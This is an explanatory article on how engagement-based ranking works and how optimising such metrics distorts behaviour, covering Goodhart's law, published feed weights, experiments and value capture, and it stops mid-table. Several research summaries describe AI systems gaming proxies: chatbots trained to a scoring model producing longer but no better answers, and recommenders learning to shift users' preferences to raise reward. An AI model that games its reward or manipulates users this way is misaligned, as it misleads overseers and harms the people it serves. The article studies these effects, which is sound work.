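# How optimising engagement metrics changes human behaviour and social relationships

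## What does it mean to optimise for engagement?

Engagement is the record of what people do on a digital service: their clicks, likes, comments and shares, how long they watch, and how often they come back. Social networks, video sites, news apps and shops all keep these records, and most use them to decide what each person sees next. The software that selects the items is called a recommender system. Under engagement-based ranking, it orders items by how much engagement a statistical model predicts each will get from that user. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a primer by academics and industry veterans, counts this among the most common designs. Researchers often compare engagement-based ranking with the older chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

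Optimising for engagement means repeatedly changing a service in whatever way raises its engagement metrics. Employers and chatbot developers tune software to similar metrics, such as tasks per hour or users' ratings of an answer, but researchers have studied social media feeds far more closely, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research.

### Why companies count clicks

Advertising pays for most large social platforms. In the third quarter of 2025 it supplied almost 98 per cent of revenue at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, or $50.08 billion of $51.24 billion, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta posts $51.24 bn revenue in Q3*. Advertisers pay for space on screens people are looking at, so an extra minute of use makes room for more ads. Meta showed 14 per cent more ads than a year earlier and charged 10 per cent more for each. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors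 that AI-powered recommendations were lifting engagement, with time spent up 5 per cent on Facebook. A year later Meta (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion, up another 26 per cent. Longer visits are only one cause of such growth, since a company can also add users or target its ads better. But heavier use also helps with targeting because it gives the company more data about its users, as Moehring and colleagues point out.

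Platforms optimise for engagement partly for money, but also because the data is abundant. Every scroll produces some, while a survey reaches a fraction of users and asks them about a fraction of posts. Moehring and colleagues write that platforms rely on engagement mainly because it costs much less to collect in bulk. Ziv Epstein, who studies the feed of X (formerly Twitter), similarly says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that engagement is "easy to measure". Engagement data also arrives quickly. A team that moves a button in the morning can count clicks by the evening, but finding out whether a year on the service left people better informed or closer to their friends takes a year and requires a survey.

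### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X (2026) has published the code behind its main feed, so the steps are open to inspection. When someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows. Others come from a search across the whole network for posts that resemble what the person has responded to before. The system throws out duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a model then estimates the probability that this reader will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is a number that the company sets, and adds up the results:

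Score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …, with one term for each action.

Finally it sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

An example with invented numbers makes the role of the weights clearer. Suppose the model has made these predictions for one reader:

| Predicted action | Post A: a friend's holiday photograph | Post B: an angry claim about a local election |
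|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reply | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, and a reply and a share each have a weight of 2. The photograph scores 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.36 and the election post scores 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.26, so the photograph ranks first. The company then raises the weight of a reply to 10 because it wants more conversation. The photograph now scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.52, but the election post scores 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.74 and ranks first, as it would with any reply weight above 4.5. Changing this one setting changes what the person sees first, even though the posts, the reader and the predictions stay the same.

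Real formulas have more terms. By August 2026 X's model was making about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk through the code. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report minus 234. These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a single reader will take each action, not counts of past actions, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to matter. If a reader has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.025 to the score; if the same reader has a one in ten thousand chance of reporting it, the report term subtracts 0.023. X then adjusts the total. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and a post from an account the reader does not follow keeps 75 per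 cent.

Companies change these numbers often. Twitter released its ranking code in 2023 and had already updated the published weights once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*. A more recent change at X closely resembles the invented example. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke. X had therefore given the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, as Engadget reported in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The boost in the code is smaller. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which quadruples it, and applies only to original posts between people who follow each other. Bier said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer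 saw no such drop, though one person's feed is weak evidence.

### Who does the optimising

The ranking model is the most obvious place where optimisation happens. Engineers train it on logs of past behaviour, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match what people went on to do. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a loop in which the system chooses what people see, people react, and their reactions become the next round of training data. Because people can react only to what the system has shown them, a subject that rarely appears in anyone's feed leaves little evidence that anyone would have liked it.

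Product teams optimise as well, mainly through A/B tests. The company splits some of its users at random into two groups, gives one group a new version of the product and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the new version. If a brighter notification badge raises visits by 0.4 per cent over two weeks, the team keeps it and tests another change, such as new ranking weights. After hundreds of tests, the product has changed a great deal in ways that raise the chosen metric, even if nobody planned the overall result. Moehring and colleagues note that companies reward teams for quick gains, and a short test cannot detect slow damage. Showing people less variety, for example, may raise engagement this month but wear them out over a year. The usual remedy is a holdout group, which stays on the old version so that the company can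 see differences that emerge later. Moehring and colleagues recommend keeping this group for at least twelve months.

Creators move towards the formats and subjects that draw engagement, as De Pasquale and colleagues observe, because the ranking then shows their posts to more people. They can do this without seeing the formula, but seeing it helps. After X published its weights, the trade site Social Media Today listed them for marketers, loosely describing them as points per action, and advised anyone who wanted reach on X to "optimize for re-sharing". Facebook's 2018 decision to give comments and reshares more points than likes is the best-known case of a company prompting creators to adjust in this way.

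These adjustments happen at different speeds. A feed re-sorts in under a second, a product team adjusts over weeks, and people who post may take months to learn what gets engagement. An experiment that changes only the sorting doesn't change what the teams or the people posting do.

### What people want, and how far they move

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's behaviour, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Someone who watches videos until one in the morning has revealed a preference for videos, but may say the next day that they would rather have gone to bed. Either kind of evidence can mislead, because people shade their survey answers to look better and click on things they regret. Clickbait is the standard example of the latter, and WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* uses it to argue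 that a click does not prove an item was any good. Engagement-based ranking relies mostly on revealed preference, though some platforms also use survey answers, and several research groups have proposed going much further. Moehring and colleagues add that much behaviour is ambiguous. People comment on posts they enjoy and on posts they can't stand, so a comment alone does not show whether they liked the post.

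Much of the research on feeds concerns politics, and its most common measure is affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A person who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. The gap measures feelings rather than policy views, so two neighbours may agree about taxes and still detest each other's parties. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

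Other studies measure well-being, knowledge or loneliness, each on its own scale, and researchers compare them by converting results into standard deviations (SD). An SD measures how widely people differ on an outcome; on a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If thermometer gaps have an SD of 30 degrees, a treatment that narrows the gap by 3 degrees has an effect of 0.1 SD. An effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, while an effect of 0.03 SD would move them to about the 51st. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD counts as small, and many effects in research on feeds are smaller.

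### Four ways to run the experiment

The simplest way to test the effect of a feed's algorithm is to switch it off. In a series of studies with Meta, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left others with the usual one. Another team moved people between the two kinds of feed on X. Such studies can show how a platform's actual ranking affects an individual user, compared with an existing alternative. But a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because it favours whoever posts most often, and Moehring and colleagues cite evidence that it can bring in more political and untrustworthy material. The switch may also remove several things at once, including the predictions, the personal tailoring and the posts from strangers, so the engagement weights are only one possible reason why outcomes change or stay the same.

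Researchers can test a new ranking without a platform's permission by using a browser extension, a small program that a volunteer adds to a web browser and that rearranges a page before the volunteer sees it. Stray and colleagues built one that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items that Facebook, Reddit and X were about to show, sent them to the researchers' server, and returned them with some items moved, removed or added. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platform's own order, and ran the experiment for six months around the 2024 American election. This design lets researchers use real accounts to test rankings that no company offers, but it cannot reach phone apps, where a lot of scrolling takes place. The volunteers were also unusual in that they used these sites on a desktop computer and agreed to install tracking software.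 Of the 17,095 who installed it, only the 9,386 in the final sample kept it for a week and completed a survey. Finally, an extension compares the platform's ranking with one particular replacement, so if the replacement does better, the cause may be what the researchers put in rather than the removal of the engagement ranking.

To isolate the effect of the ranking formula, researchers can build a simulated platform. They choose the posts, the layout and the weights, so they can compare ranking by engagement with any other rule while holding everything else constant. These studies are less realistic, since participants scroll for a short time among people they do not know. Stray and colleagues consider the results of such laboratory studies inconclusive and question how well they apply to ordinary use. Open networks offer a compromise between control and realism. Bluesky lets outsiders supply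 feeds to its users, and *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed whose workings a user can inspect and change. MySky is a tool, not an experiment, but researchers could randomly assign people to different versions of a similar feed.

The last method is to offer a random half of a group of volunteers money to deactivate their accounts for a few weeks, then compare their mood, knowledge or politics with those of the volunteers who stayed. This tests the whole platform rather than its metric. Someone who quits Facebook loses the ranking, but also loses the messages, birthday reminders, neighbourhood group and ads, and gains some free time. If they feel better a month later, the result doesn't show whether a chronological Facebook would have helped as much.

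All of these designs miss most system-wide effects, which appear only when everyone's feed changes and posters and networks adapt. Meta's apps have about 3.5 billion daily users, so re-ranking the feeds of nine thousand people gives politicians and influencers no reason to post differently. The participants see a new selection of posts that were still written for the old formula. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform adopting their rankings for everyone would reduce polarisation by more than they measured, partly because creators would face new incentives. That is plausible but untested, and creators might equally learn to game the new ranking. Participants on a simulated platform can respond to one another, but only in small numbers and for a short time. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform miss similar effects. A student who quits alone may miss the parties that friends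 still organise on the app, whereas if the whole year group quit together, they would organise the parties somewhere else.

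## Why does a measure stop tracking its purpose once it is the target?

Clicks and watch time are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. A proxy can work well for years if people only observe it. If users who comment a lot also tend to have close friendships, a researcher can learn something about friendship by counting comments. Once a company tries to raise the number of comments, the count may stop being informative, for several reasons.

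### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, gave the idea its most quoted form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both statements are called Goodhart's law. By 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view of social statistics such as exam results. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

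Suppose an app treats comments as evidence of friendship and starts promoting posts that attract them. According to Goodhart, the link between comments and friendship will tend to weaken. Strathern's wording is more absolute because it doesn't allow for a target that remains a fairly good measure. Campbell's concern also extends to the friendships themselves, since if people pick fights to get comments, both the data and the conversations get worse. All three claims can hold even if nobody starts valuing the number for its own sake. Researchers study that separate change as surrogation and value capture.

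### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, comes from ordinary error. A video's predicted watch time depends on how good the video is, but also on irrelevant features such as a slow introduction. The videos with the highest predictions will tend to be good and to start slowly, so they will be less good than the predictions suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest mechanism to deal with, because anyone who knows the usual size of the error can discount the scores. In a feed, though, discounting every score by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged. Discounting helps only if some kinds of post have noisier scores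 and get a bigger discount.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Someone who watches cooking videos for half an hour probably likes them more than someone who leaves after three minutes, but someone who watches for seven hours may just be unable to sleep. If a team worked out the link between watching and enjoyment from sessions of under an hour, its data cannot show whether that link holds for much longer sessions.

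Sometimes a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't influence it. People with many friends on an app get more notifications and also enjoy the app more, because having friends causes both. If the company sends everyone more notifications, it raises the proxy, but people have no more friends than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots, gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

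In adversarial Goodhart, other people manipulate the measure to serve their own aims. A poster who knows that replies get a post shown to more people will end it with "Agree or disagree?" Others pay click farms or run bots that imitate readers. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that this is worthwhile because early engagement earns a post more promotion. Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law as adversarial Goodhart, along with the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

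*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post about an earlier version of the list, argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is a good one, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapses under pressure, whereas regressional error leaves the relationship intact and only disappoints people who took the scores at face value.

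### The arithmetic of selection

A simple model can show how much value readers lose through ordinary measurement error. Suppose each post has a value V to its reader and an irrelevant pull E, from a startling thumbnail for example, and its engagement score is U = V + E. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The feed shows the top 1 per cent of posts by U. This model assumes that the reader has one settled view of what a post is worth, unlike models of users with conflicting preferences.

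On a standard bell curve, the top 1 per cent average 2.67 SDs above the mean, so a feed that could rank by V would deliver an average value of 2.67. U is the sum of two independent quantities, V and E, so its SD is √2, or 1.41. The top 1 per cent by U therefore have an average score of 2.67 × 1.41 = 3.77. V and E contribute equally to that score, so the average value of these posts is half of it, or 1.88. Ranking by engagement thus delivers about 71 per cent of the value that ranking by V would, while posts picked at random would average zero.

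The other 1.88 is irrelevant pull, so the thumbnails in this feed are far more startling than average. The score is also less informative within the top 1 per cent of posts, where the correlation between U and V is only about 0.30, compared with 0.71 across all posts.

In the model so far, E follows a bell curve, so extreme values are very rare. In reality, most posts might have little pull and a few, such as a false report of a celebrity's death, an enormous amount. Statisticians call a distribution with many such extremes heavy-tailed. The table shows the average value of the selected posts as the feed becomes more selective. In the last column, E still has an SD of 1 but follows a heavy-tailed curve (a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

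| Posts selected | Ranked by V | Ranked by U, bell-curve E | Ranked by U, heavy-tailed E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Top 0.01% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

If E follows a bell curve, a post usually gets a very high score by being both good and catchy, so stricter selection keeps finding better posts. If E is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from extreme pull, and a post with that much pull can score that high without having any value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if V and E are independent and E has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average value of the selected posts falls back to the average of all posts, the same as in a random feed.

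*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that the correlation between score and value can turn negative among the top scorers when value has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. Under the paper's suggested rule of thumb, a measure with an overall correlation of 0.9 is safe for picking the top 49 per cent. Picking the top 1 per cent, as a feed does when it shows thirty posts out of three thousand candidates, would need a correlation of 0.99995.

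Posters can also raise E on purpose. In the bell-curve example, suppose one post in twenty uses a trick that adds 3 to E and nothing to V. These posts now fill about 89 per cent of the places in the top 1 per cent, and the average value there falls from 1.9 to 1.2. Other posters notice and copy the trick. Once everyone uses it, every score is 3 points higher, the ranking is the same as before, and the average value at the top returns to 1.9. But every post now contains bait, and if readers dislike bait, V itself has gone down. Campbell warned about this kind of distortion.

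### Rewarding only what can be counted

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related conclusion by studying how to pay an employee who divides effort between work that the employer can measure well and work that it can't. A journalist, for example, might split a forty-hour week between writing headlines and checking facts. A bonus for each click raises the pay for an hour spent on headlines but not for an hour of checking, so the journalist moves hours from checking to headlines. The best bonus is therefore smaller than it would be if clicks were the whole job, and it may even be zero, provided the journalist will work reasonably hard for a flat salary. The bonus would do less harm if careful checking also made for better headlines, because the two tasks would compete less for time. A publisher with excellent data on clicks and none on accuracy therefore has a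 reason to reward clicks less.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes writing an objective for an AI system as a closely related problem. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when the objective leaves something out. In their example, the designer of a feed cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

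In an invented example, a feed starts at 2 for revenue, 2 for engagement quality, and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The system raises revenue and engagement quality, first by using spare capacity and then by reducing diversity and well-being, which its objective omits. The total peaks at 20, the highest possible, when all four values are 5. But the objective still rewards trading diversity and well-being for more revenue and engagement quality, so the system continues until the first two are zero and the other two are about 7.1. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. A company that checked only in the early months would have seen the metric and the total rise together.

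Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is harsher because total utility can fall without limit. It assumes that more of each attribute is always better, that raising some attributes indefinitely means lowering others, and that past a certain point the gains no longer make up for the losses. It also assumes that the system pursues one fixed, incomplete objective as far as it can, and that at least one omitted attribute can become extremely bad. The result applies less strongly to real feeds because miserable users can leave, so some of the damage eventually appears in the engagement data.

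Two possible remedies come from the same model. The system could hold the omitted attributes constant while it improves the others, though someone would first have to identify them. Or the designer could keep replacing the objective, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that point. If the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between revisions, every step is an improvement until the attributes matter about equally. Platforms already revise their ranking weights often, but the designer in the model can see all four attributes before each revision, whereas a platform's logs do not record well-being.

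### Raising the score by changing the user

The models above take the reader's tastes as given, but a recommender can also score higher if its users change. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy improves if it learns to predict better, but also if its users become more predictable. This can happen if unpredictable people leave or if those who stay develop narrower interests. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data.

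They tested which training methods lead programs to exploit such a shift. In one test, a program had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the most accurate guess was zero for each. The researchers added a loophole: a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to guess. Programs trained in the ordinary way, which corrected only the current error, did not use the loophole. When the researchers also trained many copies at once and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the programs could learn to use the loophole heavily, even though the definition of success had not changed. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with this extra selection step made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further.

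The simulation by Krueger and colleagues shows that a selection process can favour changes in people's interests without anyone intending it. A/B testing is also a selection process, and a version that made people use the service more out of habit would win just as a version that served them better would. The researchers built the drift in interests into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that news services cause such drift.

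A system that plans ahead has a more direct incentive to change what users like. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, so it may accept a poor result now for a better one later. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A recommender rewarded for long-term engagement therefore gains by moving people towards those tastes. In the paper's simulation, reinforcement learning drove users' preferences to a single spot, and a recommender that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. On the paper's measure of unwanted change, the long-term system did 35 per cent worse than the short-term one, which did 40 per cent worse than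 a version with a penalty for shifting preferences.

Carroll and colleagues used the way tastes would drift under random recommendations as their baseline for natural change. That baseline is debatable because a random feed also influences people. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured the extent to which undesirable shifts occur in practice. They described long-term optimisation as a growing trend, but four years later De Pasquale and colleagues still considered reinforcement learning in recommenders largely experimental.

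El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a simpler simulation, in which a designer underestimates how attached users become to what they have already seen. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and scored each one twice, once using the true strength of attachment and once using the designer's mistaken figure. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8 across all the candidates. But the algorithm with the highest mistaken score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the candidates was 56,539.

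Recent closed-loop models apply the same idea to opinions. Recommendations change opinions, opinions change what people click on, and clicks change the next recommendations. In a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues, a recommender showed one user articles from either extreme of a topic. The user's opinion became more extreme, which produced more clicks. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated many users who could like, dislike or ignore each item and vary how long they watched it. Populations that began neutral were prone to polarise, but those that began polarised did not become more so. Adding viral content, promoted because it was popular with other users, could reduce polarisation.

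Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask how heavily a platform can reward engagement before the loop misbehaves. For one user and one topic, their condition for a well-behaved system is

p + d > e² / 4c,

where e is the weight on engagement, p the penalty for extreme opinions, d the penalty for moving opinions away from where they would otherwise settle, and c the penalty for strong recommendations. If p + d and c both equal 1, then e must stay below 2. Because e is squared, doubling the weight on engagement means that the platform needs four times the penalty for extreme or displaced opinions. Mariano and Frasca's longer paper, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), catalogues what can go wrong when conditions of this kind fail. Opinions may grow without limit,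 for instance, or there may be no best recommendation policy at all.

But the model's formula for engagement multiplies the user's opinion by the slant of the recommendation, so engagement is highest when both are extreme. The model shows what follows if extreme recommendations engage people with extreme opinions, but it doesn't test whether they do. All the work on systems that change their users relies on models and simulations, so experiments are needed to measure the size of any effect on real people.

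### When a proxy keeps working

Strathern's sentence is too strong as a universal claim. In the bell-curve example, the engagement score becomes a poor guide to differences among the top posts, but selecting more strictly by it still yields better posts. A measure can become less informative without becoming harmful to pursue. An imperfect measure can also be worth using if the alternative is unrelated to value.

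In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) distinguish four possible outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. This happens when value is heavy-tailed and error is not, for example if a few posts mattered enormously to their readers and no thumbnail had a comparable pull. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal fades but the goal keeps rising. They show that this holds when value and error follow bell curves, even if the two are related, as long as value varies more than error. Under weak Goodhart the goal stops short of its maximum, and under strong Goodhart it falls to its minimum.

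Whether the goal collapses depends on how error relates to value, as well as on the shape of the error's tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the least valuable items have the largest errors. The goal then collapses, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what happens when error and value are independent. A feed would be in this position if its most irresistible posts were also its worst. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in two scoring models for chatbots, but they warn that their reassuring results depend on the assumption that error and value are independent, which probably fails in practice.

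Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of these tails in real applications. A platform could start by asking users to rate posts from every level of the ranking, including posts it would not normally show. If ratings keep rising up to the highest-ranked posts, the proxy still tracks its purpose at the current level of optimisation. If they level off or fall among the highest scores, more optimisation of the same metric will not help, and the platform could do better by ranking less strictly or changing what it counts. It would have to repeat the survey as posters adapted.

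## When do people adopt the number as their own goal?

A poster who ends every message with "Agree or disagree?" may know that getting replies is not the same as having a good conversation. That poster is gaming the measure and would stop if the platform stopped rewarding replies. Someone else might join the platform for good conversation, watch the reply count for a year, and come to believe that a post with many replies must have started a good conversation. This is metric substitution, in which a person pursues the measure and no longer notices that it stood for something else.

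Behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone has adopted the number as their own goal, because two people with different goals might write identical posts. Snapchat, a messaging app, displays a "Snapstreak", the number of consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, describes users who keep their streaks alive by sending everyone a black photograph every day. Some of them may feel that the streak is the friendship, while others may find it a chore but not want to be the one who ends it.

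### Managers who confuse the measure with the strategy

A firm that wants satisfied customers cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it tracks a survey score, and its managers may start to treat the score as satisfaction itself. In *Lost in Translation*, the accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this tendency surrogation and ran two experiments on how pay affects it. Some participants were paid according to a single measure of a strategic aim, and others according to several measures of the same aim. Those paid on a single measure were more likely to treat it as the strategy and choose whatever raised it, even when that worked against the strategy.

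This tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive to raise the score, and also when they changed the pay so that participants lost money by raising it. Self-interest could therefore explain only part of the tendency, since people who pursued the score just for the money would have stopped.

Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, a concept from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead. For instance, people asked how satisfied they are with their lives may report their mood that afternoon. This happens when the answer to the hard question does not come readily to mind, the answer to a related question does, and the person doesn't notice the substitution. Whether customers are satisfied is a hard question, but a manager can look up last month's survey score in seconds.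 Substitution is harder when there are several measures. If the survey score and the number of complaints both go up, the manager has to think about what satisfaction means.

In 2013 the same three researchers reported that managers surrogated less if they had helped to select the strategy. Only taking part in discussions about it did not have the same effect. Paul Black and colleagues found that people may surrogate on a measure simply because someone reports it to them, even without pay. This matters for social media, where most people earn nothing from their likes.

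Jeremiah Bentley's 2019 experiment suggests that gaming a measure can lead people to substitute it for the real goal. Participants with a bonus tied to one measure distorted their decisions to raise it, then changed their beliefs about how much it contributed to the real outcome. Bentley argues that people dislike acting against their beliefs, so they adjust the beliefs. Letting participants explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the change in beliefs. A poster who starts using bait cynically might likewise come to think of it as good writing, though Bentley studied business decisions rather than posts.

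### Value capture

While surrogation involves a manager losing sight of a goal set by the firm, *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), concerns people's own values. Value capture begins when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of those values. They then make their decisions in that part of life mainly by the simplified version, without adapting it. Nguyen's opening example is a couple who, while on holiday with friends, refused to go to the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not reached their Fitbit step goals.

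This definition excludes much ordinary use of numbers. Someone who counts steps for a few months and drops the counter if their body feels no better is using a proxy under control. So is an aspiring immigration lawyer who weighs a law school's rank against what it teaches. But the definition includes what Nguyen calls application capture. An academic may judge each of their papers by its citations while still sincerely saying that they care about truth and understanding, so a survey of their values would not detect the change.

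Nguyen begins his argument that capture does harm with how people discover what suits them. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he suggests that they try out a goal, notice whether living by it is absorbing or dreary, and adjust. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he pursued ever higher difficulty grades, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then tried to climb elegantly and began to enjoy it.

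In this argument, metrics leave out whatever takes local knowledge to judge, because large institutions need figures that strangers can collect, compare and add up. The historian Theodore Porter gives the example of land in England. A hide was the area needed to support an average family, so it was larger on poor soil than in a fertile valley, and only local people could say how large. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can count acres, but won't learn from them how many families the land can feed. Such a measure is useful to an institution only if individuals can't alter it. Anyone who adopts it as a value, even willingly, therefore gives up the kind of adjustment that rescued Nguyen's climbing.

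Nguyen suggests that people adopt a number as their own goal partly because numbers are easy to understand, and people tend to trust what they understand easily. A shared number also makes choices easier to defend, since "it ranks higher" needs less explanation than "I felt at home there". And a clear score offers some of the relief of a game, in which players know what they are trying to do and how well they have done it.

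His main evidence is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants used to compare schools with quite different missions, but after the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, most applicants chose largely by rank. Some had a practical reason, since employers also look at the rankings, but Espeland and Sauder concluded that a majority cared about rank for its own sake. They drew on online discussions among applicants, which are better evidence of what applicants talked about than of why they cared.

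The argument also depends on what the person would have done without the metric. A keen climber who starts aiming for higher grades may lose a better goal, while someone who did not exercise before buying a step counter may have lost nothing.

### Likes as a score for conversation

People talk to persuade, to make friends, to work something out or to pass the time. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021), Nguyen argues that Twitter encourages users to replace all these aims with getting more likes, retweets and followers.

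A like usually records a first reaction. A reader who is still thinking about a difficult post three weeks later is unlikely to go back and like it, so a poster who judges success by likes will tend to make points that readers already accept. Likes also show how many people a post pleased, but not how much it mattered to any of them. Nguyen sometimes thinks a remark is worth making in class even if he expects it to reach only one or two students. On Twitter, the same remark would look like a failure next to a joke that mildly amused two hundred people. Even if every like perfectly reflected what its sender valued, a community where everyone chased likes would become less varied, because people who used to speak for different reasons would all be trying to please the same crowd.

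The effect of these counts depends on how people treat them. Some people use them only as information about the size of their audience. Some adopt them as lasting goals. Others play Twitter as a game, wanting likes while they are logged in and forgetting about them afterwards. Nguyen thinks these players do harm even though their values have not changed, because they say whatever scores well and their readers assume they mean it.

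His argument is about the counts that users can see, which would also appear under posts in a chronological feed. An experiment that only switches off engagement-based ranking therefore does not test his argument, but one that hides the counts could. Browning and Adams (2023), in *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*, reject the comparison with games altogether. A like can also simply be a sign that somebody enjoyed the post, and a writer who cares about readers has good reason to want to know that.

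Nguyen's latest book, *The Score* (January 2026), brings these ideas to a general audience. According to a 99% Invisible podcast episode, also called *The Score*, the book opens with his own career. He absorbed his profession's habit of ranking journals, became so bored with what he was writing that he nearly quit philosophy, and recovered by ignoring the rankings and following his curiosity. Henderson's *The games we want to be playing* explains the book's contrast between striving players, who enjoy the struggle to win, and achievement players, who care only about the result. A striving player can lose at cards and still enjoy the evening. The book offers less help to people who want to escape a score in ordinary life, and Martin's *Book Review* (2026) quotes Nguyen admitting, "I don't have a great answer here."

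### Experiments on counting steps and pages

*The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) tested whether keeping count of an enjoyable activity makes it less enjoyable. In the first of six experiments, students coloured in shapes for ten minutes, and half of them saw a running total. Those who saw the total coloured more shapes (8.7 on average, against 6.9) but enjoyed the task less. They also used fewer colours, and independent judges rated their drawings as less creative. The other experiments used pedometers and page counts, and enjoyment fell each time.

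| Activity and participants | Enjoyment without a count (1–7) | Enjoyment with a count (1–7) | Fall in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, 105 students | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
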